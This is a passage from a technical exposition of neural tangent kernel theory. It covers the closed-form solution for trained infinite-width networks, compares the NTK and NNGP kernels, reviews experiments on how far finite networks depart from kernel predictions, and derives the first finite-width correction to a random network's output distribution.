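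where *u* and *v* have the same distribution as in the recursion for *K*. The NNGP kernel *K* on the right comes from training the newest layer, and the other term comes from training all the layers below it.

When the two inputs are equal, the factor in front of $\Theta^{(\ell)}$ is χ, the same number that determines whether signals and gradients vanish in a deep network. Below criticality, the contribution of the early layers shrinks exponentially with depth. In a critical ReLU network whose preactivations have variance 1, each layer contributes exactly 1 to Θ(*x*, *x*). In a network of depth 4, three quarters of this value therefore comes from weights below the output layer, so the hidden weights take part in learning even though the hidden neurons' responses stay fixed.

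Jacot and colleagues' proof took the layers to infinite width one at a time and assumed an activation function with a bounded second derivative. This rules out the ReLU, which has a corner, but they thought the assumption was not really needed and used ReLUs in their own experiments. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) instead let all hidden layers grow together. They compared the network with its linearisation, the model that keeps only *f* and its first derivative at the starting weights. For the squared error, the two outputs differ by at most order $1/\sqrt n$, however long training lasts. This result requires $\lambda_{\min}$ to be positive and the learning rate to be less than $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the matrix of NTK values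 between training inputs.

### The trained network in closed form

With a constant Θ, the equation for the output is linear and we can solve it. Write $\tilde\Theta$ for the matrix of NTK values between training inputs and $f_0$ for the network before training. At the end of training,

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_{\alpha,\beta}\Theta(x,x_\alpha)\,\big(\tilde\Theta^{-1}\big)_{\alpha\beta}\,\big(y_\beta - f_0(x_\beta)\big).$$

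The trained network equals its random initial function plus a correction for its initial errors on the training inputs, which the kernel extends to other inputs. At each training input, the formula returns the training output exactly. Because $f_0$ is Gaussian and the formula is linear in it, the trained networks also form a Gaussian process. Setting $f_0$ to zero gives their mean, which is kernel regression with the NTK. Kernel regression is a standard method that predicts a weighted sum of the training outputs, and Simon and colleagues list it among the settings in which theorists can solve learning exactly.

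Take one training input $x_1$ with correct output $y$. The matrix is then a single number, and

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \frac{\Theta(x,x_1)}{\Theta(x_1,x_1)}\,\big(y - f_0(x_1)\big).$$

For the ReLU there are explicit formulas, which Bietti and Bach (2020) set out in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*. With one hidden layer, no biases, critical weights and inputs scaled so that every preactivation has variance 1, the NTK of two inputs at an angle θ is

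$$\Theta = \frac{\sin\theta + 2(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

The kernel is 2 when the inputs coincide and 0.942 when they are 60° apart, so the ratio is 0.471. Suppose the correct output is 1, and a particular network starts at 0.2 on the training input and −0.3 on a test input 60° away. Training removes the error of 0.8 on the training input and moves the test output by 0.471 × 0.8, from −0.3 to about 0.08. A different draw of the initial weights would give different outputs before and after training. Across all draws, the test output after training has mean 0.471 and variance 0.648, compared with a variance of 1 before training.

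The solution also shows that the error on the training input shrinks as $e^{-\eta\Theta(x_1,x_1)t}$. With many training inputs, the errors split into components along the eigenvectors of $\tilde\Theta$, and each component shrinks at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. For 512 MNIST digits and a network of depth 4, Jacot and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue was 0.0457 and the next 0.00108. The component with the largest eigenvalue was almost a constant function, so such a network corrects errors in its average output about 40 times faster than any errors in distinguishing one digit from another. Jacot and colleagues took this as an argument for stopping training early, since the components with small eigenvalues often contain mostly noise.

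### Bayesian learning uses the other kernel

The mean prediction from exact Bayesian inference at infinite width has the same form, with the NNGP kernel *K* in place of Θ. In the example above, *K* is 1 for equal inputs and 0.609 at 60°, so the posterior mean at the test input is 0.609 instead of 0.471, and the variance is 0.629 instead of 0.648.

The two methods agree if gradient descent trains only the output layer. The hidden layers then contribute nothing to Θ, which reduces to *K* if the output weights and biases have the right relative learning rates. Roberts and Yaida point out that an ensemble of very wide networks trained this way approximates exact Bayesian inference without the need to invert a large matrix.

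When all layers train, the networks' mean prediction is still the Bayesian prediction under a Gaussian prior with kernel Θ. But *K* sets the spread of their initial outputs, so the networks don't start out distributed according to that prior. As Lee and colleagues note, the trained networks are therefore not samples from the posterior of any probabilistic model, except in special cases where the two kernels are proportional, such as a network with a linear activation function and no biases.

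The variances also mean different things. In the Bayesian calculation, the variance measures uncertainty about an unobserved output. For gradient descent, it measures how much outputs differ between networks that started from different weights and fit the training data equally well. Roberts and Yaida think it not unreasonable to use this second variance as a measure of confidence too.

### The tests of 2019

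Lee and colleagues tested the theory on networks of finite width. They first measured how far the weights moved in ReLU networks with three hidden layers and various widths, trained on 128 MNIST digits for $2^{17}$ steps (about 131,000). The relative change in the weights fell as $1/\sqrt n$ in the first and last layers and as $1/n$ in the layers between, as the counting argument predicts. The change in the NTK fell roughly as $1/n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ bound in their theorem. This may be because most of the change cancels, as it does in the one-hidden-layer network, where each neuron's contribution to the change in Θ has, to leading order, the random sign of its output weight.

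In a test of the predicted output distribution, 100 tanh networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons, were trained on 128 examples, and their outputs were measured along a straight line between two training inputs from different classes. The mean and variance of the outputs followed the formulas throughout training. The Bayesian prediction from the NNGP kernel was similar to the networks' final output distribution but visibly different.

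They also trained a single ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons to tell horses from planes in 256 CIFAR-10 images. The linearised model closely predicted the network's outputs and even its individual weights. The predictions were better with the NTK measured on that network before training than with the infinite-width NTK. This makes sense because a finite network's initial kernel differs from the limit by about $1/\sqrt n$, while training changes it by only about $1/n$. Much of the theory of finite-width corrections describes how this kernel varies between random initialisations and changes during training.

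In the most demanding test, Lee and colleagues trained a wide residual network, an image-recognition architecture with convolutions and connections that skip layers, alongside its linearised model. The network had 1,024 channels (the counterpart of width in such networks) and trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in batches of 8. The outputs, losses and accuracies of the two models stayed close.

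From this they suggested that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" might be in the linear regime. That was a reasonable guess in 2019, but the test conditions favoured the theory because the networks were very wide, the learning rates small, and most of the training sets tiny. The error of the linear approximation grew with the size of the data set, although more width could make up for that. A network that agrees with its linearisation doesn't necessarily perform well, and comparisons of accuracy are less favourable to the limit.

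### What happens to the three obstacles

Counting powers of *n* has already dealt with the first obstacle to a theory of trained networks, the infinite Taylor series.

The joint distribution of *f* and its first derivative simplifies because the derivatives affect the outputs only through the inner products that make up Θ. In the infinite-width limit, Θ is the same for every network in the ensemble, so it is independent of $f_0$. The trained function is then random only because the initial function $f_0$ is, and $f_0$ is Gaussian.

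That leaves the dependence on the training algorithm. Every gradient step changes the output at *x* by some combination of the values $\Theta(x,x_\alpha)$. After any number of steps, then,

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_\alpha c_\alpha\,\Theta(x,x_\alpha).$$

The training algorithm affects only the coefficients $c_\alpha$. If training ends with a perfect fit, each training example gives one linear equation, so there are as many equations as unknown coefficients. If $\tilde\Theta$ is invertible, the only solution is the closed formula above. Roberts and Yaida reach the same conclusion by fitting the whole training set in a single step of Newton's method and showing that any series of smaller steps ends at the same function. The result holds for full-batch gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum.

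This independence has conditions, and some of them matter in practice:

- Training has to reach a perfect fit. If it stops early, the coefficients depend on the path taken so far.
- The correct outputs have to be finite. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which compares predicted probabilities with labels. If the labels are certain, the loss is smallest at infinite outputs, which no amount of training reaches. Softened labels, which leave a little probability for the wrong classes, restore finite targets.
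- The relative learning rates of the layers have to stay fixed, because they are part of Θ. Freezing the hidden layers, for example, replaces Θ by *K* and gives a different function.
- Each step has to be a linear combination of gradients. Adam, a widely used optimiser, instead rescales every parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Yang and Littwin (2023), in *Tensor Programs IVb*, show that wide networks trained with Adam also have a kernel limit, but with a nonlinear notion of kernel, so the argument above does not carry over.

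### Is it really a network with no hidden layers?

Roberts and Yaida start their comparison with linear regression on the raw inputs $x_j$. A traditional way to make it more powerful is to replace these inputs with fixed functions of them, called features, such as the products $x_j x_k$. The model can then represent curves, but it is still linear in its parameters, and we can regard it as a one-layer network that receives preprocessed inputs.

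A trained infinite-width network has exactly this form:

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_\mu \big(\theta_\mu - \theta_\mu(0)\big)\,\phi_\mu(x),\qquad \phi_\mu(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_\mu}\bigg|_{\theta(0)} .$$

The features $\phi_\mu$ are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights, evaluated at the starting weights. They are random and training does not change them, so gradient descent only chooses their coefficients. Bayesian inference does the same with fewer features, the signals of the last hidden layer. In this sense, training an infinitely wide network amounts to fitting a linear model, and Roberts and Yaida conclude that such networks are "rather shallow in terms of model complexity, however deep they may appear".

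The infinite-width limit shares two further limitations with linear regression. The average prediction is linear in the training outputs, so doubling every $y_\alpha$ doubles it. And if a network has several outputs, the training values for one don't affect the predictions for another. In a finite network, they can, because the outputs share hidden layers that change during training.

The comparison fails, however, as a statement about which functions the network can represent. A network with no hidden layers for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, has 785 parameters per output and in general cannot fit more than 785 examples exactly. Jacot and colleagues proved that with at least one hidden layer and a non-polynomial activation function, the limiting NTK is positive definite for inputs of equal norm. The matrix $\tilde\Theta$ is then invertible for any finite set of distinct such inputs,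 so the infinite-width network can fit any labels assigned to them exactly.

The example with one training input shows the difference in shape. The table gives the average prediction at a test input when the correct output at the training input is 1. These predictions come from the ReLU formulas for critical networks without biases.

| Depth | 60° apart | 90° apart | 180° apart |
|---|---|---|---|
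| 1 (no hidden layer) | 0.50 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Infinite-depth limit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a hidden layer, raising the output at $x_1$ to 1 forces the output at $-x_1$ down to −1. One hidden layer of ReLUs removes this constraint, because the neurons that are active at $x_1$ are inactive at $-x_1$. In the last row, the depth goes to infinity after the width, and deep ReLU networks slowly merge their inputs. At layer ℓ the angle between any two inputs is about 3π/ℓ, so the recursion multiplies their NTK by about 1 − 3/ℓ and then adds about 1. Their NTK therefore grows as ℓ/4, while the NTK of an input with itself grows as ℓ. In the infinite-depth limit, a single training example therefore raises the average prediction by the same amount at every other input, however near or far.

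So depth affects the infinite-width network's predictions only by changing which fixed kernel it uses. Bietti and Bach found that this effect is limited for ReLU networks. The kernel's eigenvalues determine which functions it can approximate easily, and they fall as functions vary more rapidly over the sphere of inputs. The rate of this decay is the same at every depth from one hidden layer up, apart from constant factors and some differences between even and odd functions.

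In *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Simon, Anand and DeWeese (2021) asked whether the infinite-width limit needs more than one hidden layer. For inputs of equal length, the NTK of a fully connected network depends only on the cosine *c* of the angle between two inputs, and it has the form $\sum_k a_k c^k$ with no negative coefficients. They proved that a network with one hidden layer can reproduce any kernel of this form, including some that networks with several nonlinear hidden layers cannot reproduce, and they gave an explicit formula for the activation function required. They also built one-hidden-layer networks with $2^{18}$ neurons (about 262,000) to imitate seven kernels, three of them from deep networks, and the measured NTKs were close to their targets.

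Two networks with the same limiting NTK may behave differently at finite width, where the features can change during training. In one experiment, however, a one-hidden-layer network with a custom activation function trained and generalised like a deep ReLU network over a range of finite widths.

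## How far real networks depart from the infinite-width prediction

The 2019 experiments tested whether a wide network follows its linearised model during training. Whether the infinite-width kernel predicts new examples as well as an ordinary trained network is a separate question, and the answer depends on the architecture and how the network is trained. In several comparisons, the kernel predicts better.

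### Image classifiers and their kernels

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, gave the first efficient exact algorithm for the NTK of convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and so use the same weights at every position. They ran it on all of CIFAR-10 and compared it with finite networks with 1,024 channels. Some of these networks used global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions before the output layer. They trained the networks on the squared error with plain stochastic gradient descent, and left out data augmentation, batch normalisation and similar techniques to keep the comparison fair. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

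| Depth | Network, no pooling | Its NTK | Network with pooling | Its NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

At depth 3, the kernel outperforms the network with or without pooling, although the network without pooling did not completely fit its training set. From depth 4 on, the networks with pooling outperform the kernel by 5 to 7 points. Without pooling, greater depth barely changes the kernel's performance but improves the network's by more than 15 points.

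A fixed kernel can still classify images well. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) reported 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using an NNGP kernel, local pooling and mirrored copies of the training images, which matched AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012.

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, ran a broader comparison on CIFAR-10. Their fully connected networks had 3 layers of 2,048 neurons, and their convolutional networks had 8 layers of 512 channels. In the base case, they used squared error, a small constant learning rate and no regularisation. Accuracies are rounded to whole percentages.

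| Architecture | One network | Average of 64 networks | NTK | NNGP kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 48 | 58 | 58 | 59 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 57 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Convolutional with pooling | 80 | 84 | 77 | 78 |

Averaging, shown in the third column, explains most of the kernels' wins over single networks. Kernel regression predicts the mean output over all initialisations, which the average of 64 networks approximates closely. For the first two architectures, the averaged networks match their kernels or do only slightly better, so their learned features seem to have helped little in the base case. With pooling, however, the averaged networks score 7 points above the NTK.

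The NNGP kernel, which corresponds to training only the output layer, usually did at least as well as the NTK. Training the hidden layers of an infinitely wide network therefore usually brought no benefit on these data.

Networks are more likely to match the theory in the base case than under ordinary training practice. Learning rates above the limit for linear models push a network out of the linear regime, and so can weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards their starting values. In the NTK parametrisation, a convolutional network without pooling scored 61% in the base case, 76% with weight decay and early stopping, and 77% when a large learning rate was added. Its NTK scored 67%.

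Adding randomly shifted and mirrored training images raised the network's accuracy to 86%, against 73% for the best corresponding kernel. Fully connected networks also overtook their kernels, with 69% against 62%. The kernels were at some disadvantage because the computation needed for kernel regression grows with the cube of the number of examples. Lee and colleagues could therefore only average the predictions of 50 kernels, each fitted to a different altered copy of the data.

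The gap is large without pooling partly because the infinite-width limit loses the benefit of using the same weights at every position. Lee and colleagues conjectured that a network can exploit this weight sharing only far from the kernel regime. When they shifted the test images, a wide convolutional network lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, while a network with 128 channels and weight decay lost it much more slowly. With pooling, the gap was easier to narrow. A preprocessing step that reduces correlations between pixels raised the kernel's accuracy to 83% and the network's to 85%.

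### How error falls with more data

Comparing two methods at a single training-set size can mislead, because the method with the lower test error can change as data are added. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore measured how fast test error falls as the training set grows. Over a wide range of sizes, test error is roughly proportional to n^−β, where n is the number of training examples, so a larger β means that error falls faster with more data.

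The main task was to tell dogs from horses in synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. β was 0.307 for a convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer, 0.213 for the infinite-width NTK, and 0.185 for the NTK measured on the finite network before training. At these rates, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data for the network, 26 times for the infinite-width kernel, and 42 times for the finite network's initial kernel.

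Vyas and colleagues used the NTK parametrisation and trained the network and both kernels with the same optimiser, so that all three would agree at infinite width. The gap persisted under every change they tried within the usual range. The network's β was 0.276 with 16 channels, 0.279 with 1,024, and 0.262 when they cut the learning rate tenfold.

When the training set was held at 4,000 examples, widening the network improved it at first, but beyond some width its error rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The rise was clearer in a second task, telling odd from even house numbers, where a smaller training set of 1,000 examples made it possible to test up to 4,096 channels. These results are consistent with the convergence theorem, but in these tasks the network gets worse as it approaches its limit, and the widths used in practice are well short of that limit.

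Some finite-width corrections let the NTK change during training but hold tensors of higher derivatives constant. Vyas and colleagues report that those tensors changed significantly in their networks, and that a model using the tensors' initial values did not match the networks' performance. They conclude that such theories may need much larger widths than those used in practice, particularly for training sets of realistic size.

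### Are practical networks wide enough?

If a network is close to its kernel limit, the limit should predict things other than accuracy. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) tested three such predictions in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*.

Natural gradient descent is an optimiser that takes into account how strongly each direction in parameter space affects the outputs. It is guaranteed to converge quickly if the outputs' derivatives barely change within a certain distance of the starting weights. Specifically, a measure of this change must stay below 1/2. Wenger and colleagues found that it was above 1/2 for a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 10 million neurons, on a toy problem with 16 training points. In theory the change in the derivatives shrinks as the width to the power −1/6, so reducing it tenfold takes a million times as many neurons. For a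 10-layer residual network on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the measure was many orders of magnitude too large. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover either network. However, the condition is sufficient for fast convergence but not necessary, and they tested it at random points near the start instead of along the path of training, so a network could fail this test and still train almost linearly.

Bandit problems test uncertainty estimates more directly. In these problems, an algorithm repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the reward of that action, so it has to balance exploring uncertain actions against repeating good ones. The NeuralUCB algorithm uses NTK theory to decide how much weight to give uncertainty. In networks of depth 3, this weight grew so quickly that the algorithm did almost nothing but explore. On standard benchmarks it was often no better than choosing at random, and raising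 the width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference. A small constant weight worked best, and the original NeuralUCB experiments had also used a constant.

The last prediction is that wide networks forget less when they learn several tasks in sequence, because their weights hardly move. This held for shallow ReLU networks on rotated MNIST digits. In residual networks trained on a sequence of image tasks, forgetting fell with width only if training was short, mainly because the networks had learned less to begin with. When Wenger and colleagues trained them to high accuracy on each task, extra width no longer reduced forgetting, and the weights moved a long way even at widths beyond those in practical use. The wide residual network in the 2019 tests stayed close to its linearised model, but it had 1,024 channels and was trained with a small learning rate.

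### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, tested the equivalence between networks and kernels on data that should suit it. They drew random functions of 15 inputs from a Gaussian process whose kernel was the NTK of a network with one hidden layer. In each of 50 trials, they trained on two thirds of 1,000 points and predicted the rest. The root-mean-square error was 0.063 for regression with the true kernel, 0.207 for a trained network with one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons, and 0.192 for one with two hidden layers. The NNGP kernel did about as well as the NTK, as it had on CIFAR-10.

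No method can have a lower average error than the true kernel here, but it is surprising that such wide networks had three times its error. One known difference explains only part of this gap. The equivalence theorem of Arora and colleagues assumes that the network's output is multiplied by a small number so that its initial function is nearly zero, and Liu and colleagues do not mention doing this. If the rest of the theory held, the leftover initial function should add an error only about as large as the kernel's, for a total of about 0.09.

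Unfinished training is another possible explanation, since components with small eigenvalues take very long to learn. Liu and colleagues trained the one-hidden-layer network for 3,000 passes through the data and the deeper one for 6,000. The longer training could also explain the deeper network's lower error, which they cite as evidence against the theory because the kernels showed no similar improvement. They suspect that the assumption that weights barely move is too strong. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, so it is weaker evidence than the image experiments of Vyas and colleagues.

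Mallak, Maalouf and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Reboot*, compared the infinite-width kernel with a finite network on neural fields, which are networks that store a single image as a function from a pixel's coordinates to its colour. The finite network had five hidden layers of 256 neurons. They measured quality in decibels, where a gain of 3 halves the squared error. On a photograph of flowers with every pixel given, the kernel scored 102 and the network scored 32 after 1,000 training steps. The kernel's high score mainly confirms that kernel regression fits its training data exactly. When they also limited the kernel model to 1,000 steps, it scored only 19, so the network learned this image much faster than a linear model with fixed features.

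They also cut a hole in the photograph and had both methods fill it. The kernel scored better inside the hole, with 12 against the network's 9, but it left a blur with rough edges, while the network drew something like flowers. Mallak and colleagues prefer the network's result. A blur can have a lower squared error because a misplaced petal adds more error than an average colour does. The example shows that the two methods can produce different results, but it can't establish how common the difference is, because it covers only one image and a network stopped after 1,000 steps.

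DeOliveira, Gerych and Rundensteiner, in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Infinite-Width NTKs for Characterizing and Improving Model Training* (2025), used the kernels for a less demanding task, learning about a data set or an architecture before any training. For a 10-layer fully connected architecture on CIFAR-10, computing the kernel values took 46 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 4,563 seconds to train a network with layers of 10,000 neurons for 100 passes. Using only the kernels, they ranked several architectures in roughly the order that training later produced and correctly identified the best one.

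DeOliveira and colleagues also gave 20% of the training images random labels and used a kernel-based score to decide which images to check first. Checking the first fifth of the images in this order found 60% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10 and 96% on MNIST, whereas checking a fifth at random would find 20%. These results do not contradict the earlier ones, because ranking architectures or spotting suspicious labels is much less demanding than matching a network's accuracy. Arora and colleagues had already noticed that kernels fitted to only 2,000 images ranked architectures much as full training did.

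*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* describes the NTK as useful for diagnosing and interpreting networks, but *Depth-induced NTK* (2025) reports that attempts to apply the width-based kernel to deep networks have either lost considerable performance or needed impractical starting weights.

### Missing representations or the wrong optimiser?

The usual explanation for the gap is that only the finite network can adapt its features to the task. Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, argues that this explanation is insufficient and that at least part of the gap comes from the optimiser. Standard kernel limits model training by plain gradient descent, while practitioners mostly use Adam or similar methods.

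Sernau starts by proving that, in an infinitely wide layer, any change in the distribution of features can be replaced by a change in the output weights that produces the same function. The layer already contains every feature that its neurons could learn, so the output layer can give more weight to the useful ones and less to the rest. Freezing the features therefore does not reduce the network's expressive power.

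But the limiting NTK can already fit any labels on distinct inputs of equal length, so expressive power was never the problem. Many functions fit the same training data, and they differ on new inputs. Sernau adds that gradient descent on the output weights can lower the training loss whenever learning features could, but this doesn't determine which of the fitting functions the network learns.

The experiment is more persuasive. Sernau trained a six-layer transformer on C4, a large collection of web text, and replaced its fully connected blocks with different models of the same width. The standard kernel model did worse than an ordinary block whose first weight matrix was frozen. Neither can learn features in that block, so something else must explain the difference. A kernel model with an Adam-like optimiser, called Adam*, closely followed the frozen block at many widths. Sernau expects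 both to match the ordinary, unfrozen block at infinite width, but leaves that test to future work, though it matters most for deciding whether networks can do without feature learning.

The mathematics of Adam* also limits what it can explain. Adam rescales each parameter's step separately, whereas Adam* bases the rescaling on an average over all features. If the output weights start at zero, the learned function is therefore a weighted sum of kernel values, as under gradient descent, and the optimiser affects only the coefficients. (Sernau calls the kernel an NTK, but with frozen features it is the NNGP kernel *K*.) If training reaches a perfect fit to finite targets and the kernel matrix is invertible, Adam* learns the same function as plain gradient descent. It can give better predictions only when training stops before that point, as it usually does for language models.

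The image experiments test the two explanations more cleanly. If the network outperforms its kernel because of the optimiser, it should do no better than the kernel when trained with plain gradient descent. If representation learning is responsible, the network should keep its lead, and the lead should come from changes in its kernel during training.

Arora and colleagues trained their networks with plain stochastic gradient descent, and the deeper ones with pooling still led by 5 to 7 points. In Vyas and colleagues' experiments, removing momentum left the network's β at 0.310, and switching to full-batch gradient descent gave 0.294, while the infinite-width kernel stayed at 0.213 in both cases. An advantage of Adam cannot explain either group's results.

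Vyas and colleagues also measured the NTK of a network after training and used it to fit a new kernel model from scratch. The model's error was very close to the network's, even when they fitted it to examples outside the network's training set. So the change in the kernel was enough to explain the network's advantage. When fitted to just 500 examples, the kernel model performed better the larger the network's training set had been, from 1,000 examples up to about a million.

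The timing is also consistent with this. For the first 140 batches, about half a pass through the data, the network and its initial kernel model performed similarly, and the network's kernel barely changed. Their performance then diverged as the network's kernel began to improve, which it continued to do through most of training.

For these image tasks, the evidence clearly favours representation learning as the explanation. Sernau's experiment provides reasonable evidence that the optimiser also matters, at least for transformers. The two explanations are compatible, and neither implies that a kernel always performs worse than a network. When a fixed kernel already suits the task, as in the simulated data of Liu and colleagues, a network gains little by changing its features.

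Networks can learn features even at infinite width, so the gap between real networks and the infinite-width prediction does not show that infinite width itself is the cause. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) derives kernel predictors for two such settings, and in both the kernel depends on the training data.

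## The first correction to a random network's output

Training starts from random weights, so a theory of finite networks must first describe the untrained network more accurately than the Gaussian limit does. With Gaussian weights, the leading correction has size 1/*n* and comes only from the randomness of the variance $\widehat K$ that each layer passes to the next.

### A variance that the whole layer shares

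At any width, a layer's preactivations at one input are independent Gaussians of variance $\widehat K$ once we fix the layer below, so we can write

$$z_i = \sqrt{\widehat K}\; g_i ,$$

where the $g_i$ are independent Gaussians of variance 1 that do not depend on $\widehat K$. Since $\widehat K$ differs from one network in the ensemble to the next, the distribution of $z_i$ over the ensemble is a mixture of narrower and broader Gaussians. Such a mixture has more probability near zero and in the tails than a single Gaussian of the same variance.

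The fourth cumulant measures the difference. A Gaussian of variance $\widehat K$ has fourth moment $3\widehat K^2$, so

$$\mathbb E[z_i^4] - 3\,\mathbb E[z_i^2]^2 = 3\big(\mathbb E[\widehat K^2]-\mathbb E[\widehat K]^2\big) = 3\,\mathrm{Var}(\widehat K).$$

The covariance between the squares of two different neurons is $\mathrm{Var}(\widehat K)$, without the factor of 3. Nica and Ortmann (2026), in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, give the general formula for any number of inputs. The cumulant of 2*p* preactivations is a sum over all ways of pairing them up, and each pairing contributes a *p*-th cumulant of the random covariances. (Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the shorter of their two proofs.)

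In the second layer, $\widehat K$ is an average over *n* independent neurons, and its variance is $C_W^2\,\mathrm{Var}[\sigma(z)^2]/n$. Take critical ReLU neurons ($C_W=2$, no biases) whose preactivations have variance 1. A ReLU keeps half of a symmetric signal, so $\mathbb E[\sigma^2]=1/2$ and $\mathbb E[\sigma^4]=3/2$. The variance of $\sigma^2$ is then 3/2 − 1/4 = 5/4, and multiplying by 4/*n* gives 5/*n*. Since the mean of $\widehat K$ is 1,

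$$\mathbb E[\widehat K^2] = 1+\frac5n .$$

A linear layer with $C_W=1$ gives 1 + 2/*n* instead. The ReLU layer fluctuates more because about half of its neurons output zero, which leaves fewer to average over.

With a second hidden layer, the next layer's variance equals $\widehat K$ times an independent average with the same distribution, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. The mean square of this product is $(1+5/n)^2$. The table shows the results at a width of 100, where the output has variance 1.

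| Network | Mean squared variance | Fourth cumulant | To first order in 1/*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one hidden layer | 1.0200 | 0.0600 | 0.06 |
| Linear, two hidden layers | 1.0404 | 0.1212 | 0.12 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 1.0500 | 0.1500 | 0.15 |
| ReLU, two hidden layers | 1.1025 | 0.3075 | 0.30 |

To first order, the layers' contributions add. The error of this approximation is tiny for two layers but compounds in deep networks.

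The dependence between neurons is also easy to quantify. With one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, $\mathrm{Cov}(z_1^2,z_2^2)$ is 0.05. According to Nica and Ortmann's first-order formula, the joint density of two outputs equals the product of their separate densities times

$$1+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\widehat K)}{4}\,(z_1^2-1)(z_2^2-1).$$

Pairs of outputs that are both two standard deviations from zero are therefore about 11% more common than they would be if the neurons were independent. Pairs with one output that far from zero and the other near zero are about 4% less common.

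### The layer recursion

In deeper layers, $\widehat K$ averages over neurons that already depend on one another. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat K^{(\ell+1)}\big)=\frac{C_W^2}{n^2}\sum_{j,k=1}^n \mathrm{Cov}\big(\sigma(z_j^{(\ell)})^2,\,\sigma(z_k^{(\ell)})^2\big).$$

The *n* terms with *j* = *k* have size 1. The terms with *j* ≠ *k* have size 1/*n*, but there are nearly $n^2$ of them. After division by $n^2$, both groups contribute at order 1/*n*, so the dependence between neurons affects the layer as a whole even though it is negligible for any one pair.

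Write $\mathrm{Var}(\widehat K^{(\ell)})=V^{(\ell)}/n$. For one input and equal widths, the sum becomes, to leading order,

$$V^{(\ell+1)} = C_W^2\big(\mathbb E[\sigma^4]-\mathbb E[\sigma^2]^2\big)+\chi_\parallel^2\,V^{(\ell)},\qquad \chi_\parallel=\frac{dK^{(\ell+1)}}{dK^{(\ell)}},\qquad V^{(1)}=0,$$

where the averages are over a Gaussian of variance $K^{(\ell)}$. The first term is the randomness that the new layer adds, and the second is what it inherits. If a network's variance at layer ℓ is slightly too large, the error at the next layer is $\chi_\parallel$ times as large, so the variance of the error is $\chi_\parallel^2$ times as large.

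This is the one-input case of a recursion that Yaida derived in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths* (2019) for any number of inputs and any activation function. Nica and Ortmann credit Yaida with the first recursion of this kind. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin then extended the method to training, and Hanin proved the results for untrained networks, including that the cumulant of order 2*k* shrinks as $n^{1-k}$. The sixth cumulant is therefore of order $1/n^2$, so a first-order theory can leave it out.

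In a critical ReLU network, $\chi_\parallel=1$ and *K* stays constant, so *V* grows by $5K^2$ per layer. In a critical linear network it grows by $2K^2$. If the hidden layers have different widths, Yaida finds that the variance of $\widehat K$ at the output of the ReLU network is

$$5K^2\left(\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}+\dots+\frac1{n_{L-1}}\right).$$

Narrow layers contribute the most to this sum. With hidden layers of 100 and 1,000 neurons and *K* = 1, the sum is 0.055, and making the second layer infinitely wide would only reduce it to 0.05.

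Fluctuations in the variance can also shift its average. Let *F* be the function that takes one layer's variance to the next. The average of $F(\widehat K)$ differs from $F(K)$ by about half the second derivative of *F* times the variance of $\widehat K$. For ReLU networks *F* is a straight line, so the average variance at a single input is exactly its infinite-width value. For tanh networks *F* is concave, which makes the average slightly smaller than at infinite width. The second layer's average doesn't shift in either case, because the first layer's preactivations are exactly Gaussian with a fixed variance.

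The recursion also describes how fluctuations at different inputs are related. In a linear network with one hidden layer, if two inputs have variance 1 and correlation ρ, the covariance between the network's amplifications of them is $2\rho^2/n$. If the inputs are orthogonal, the size of the response to one therefore gives no information about the size of the response to the other. ReLU networks lose this property after the first hidden layer because ReLU layers make orthogonal inputs positively correlated. Nica and Ortmann's simulations confirm the resulting dependence.

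### The corrected density

The second and fourth cumulants are enough to write down the distribution to first order. For an output of variance 1 and fourth cumulant $\kappa_4$, the density is approximately

$$p(z)\approx \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left[1+\frac{\kappa_4}{24}\big(z^4-6z^2+3\big)\right].$$

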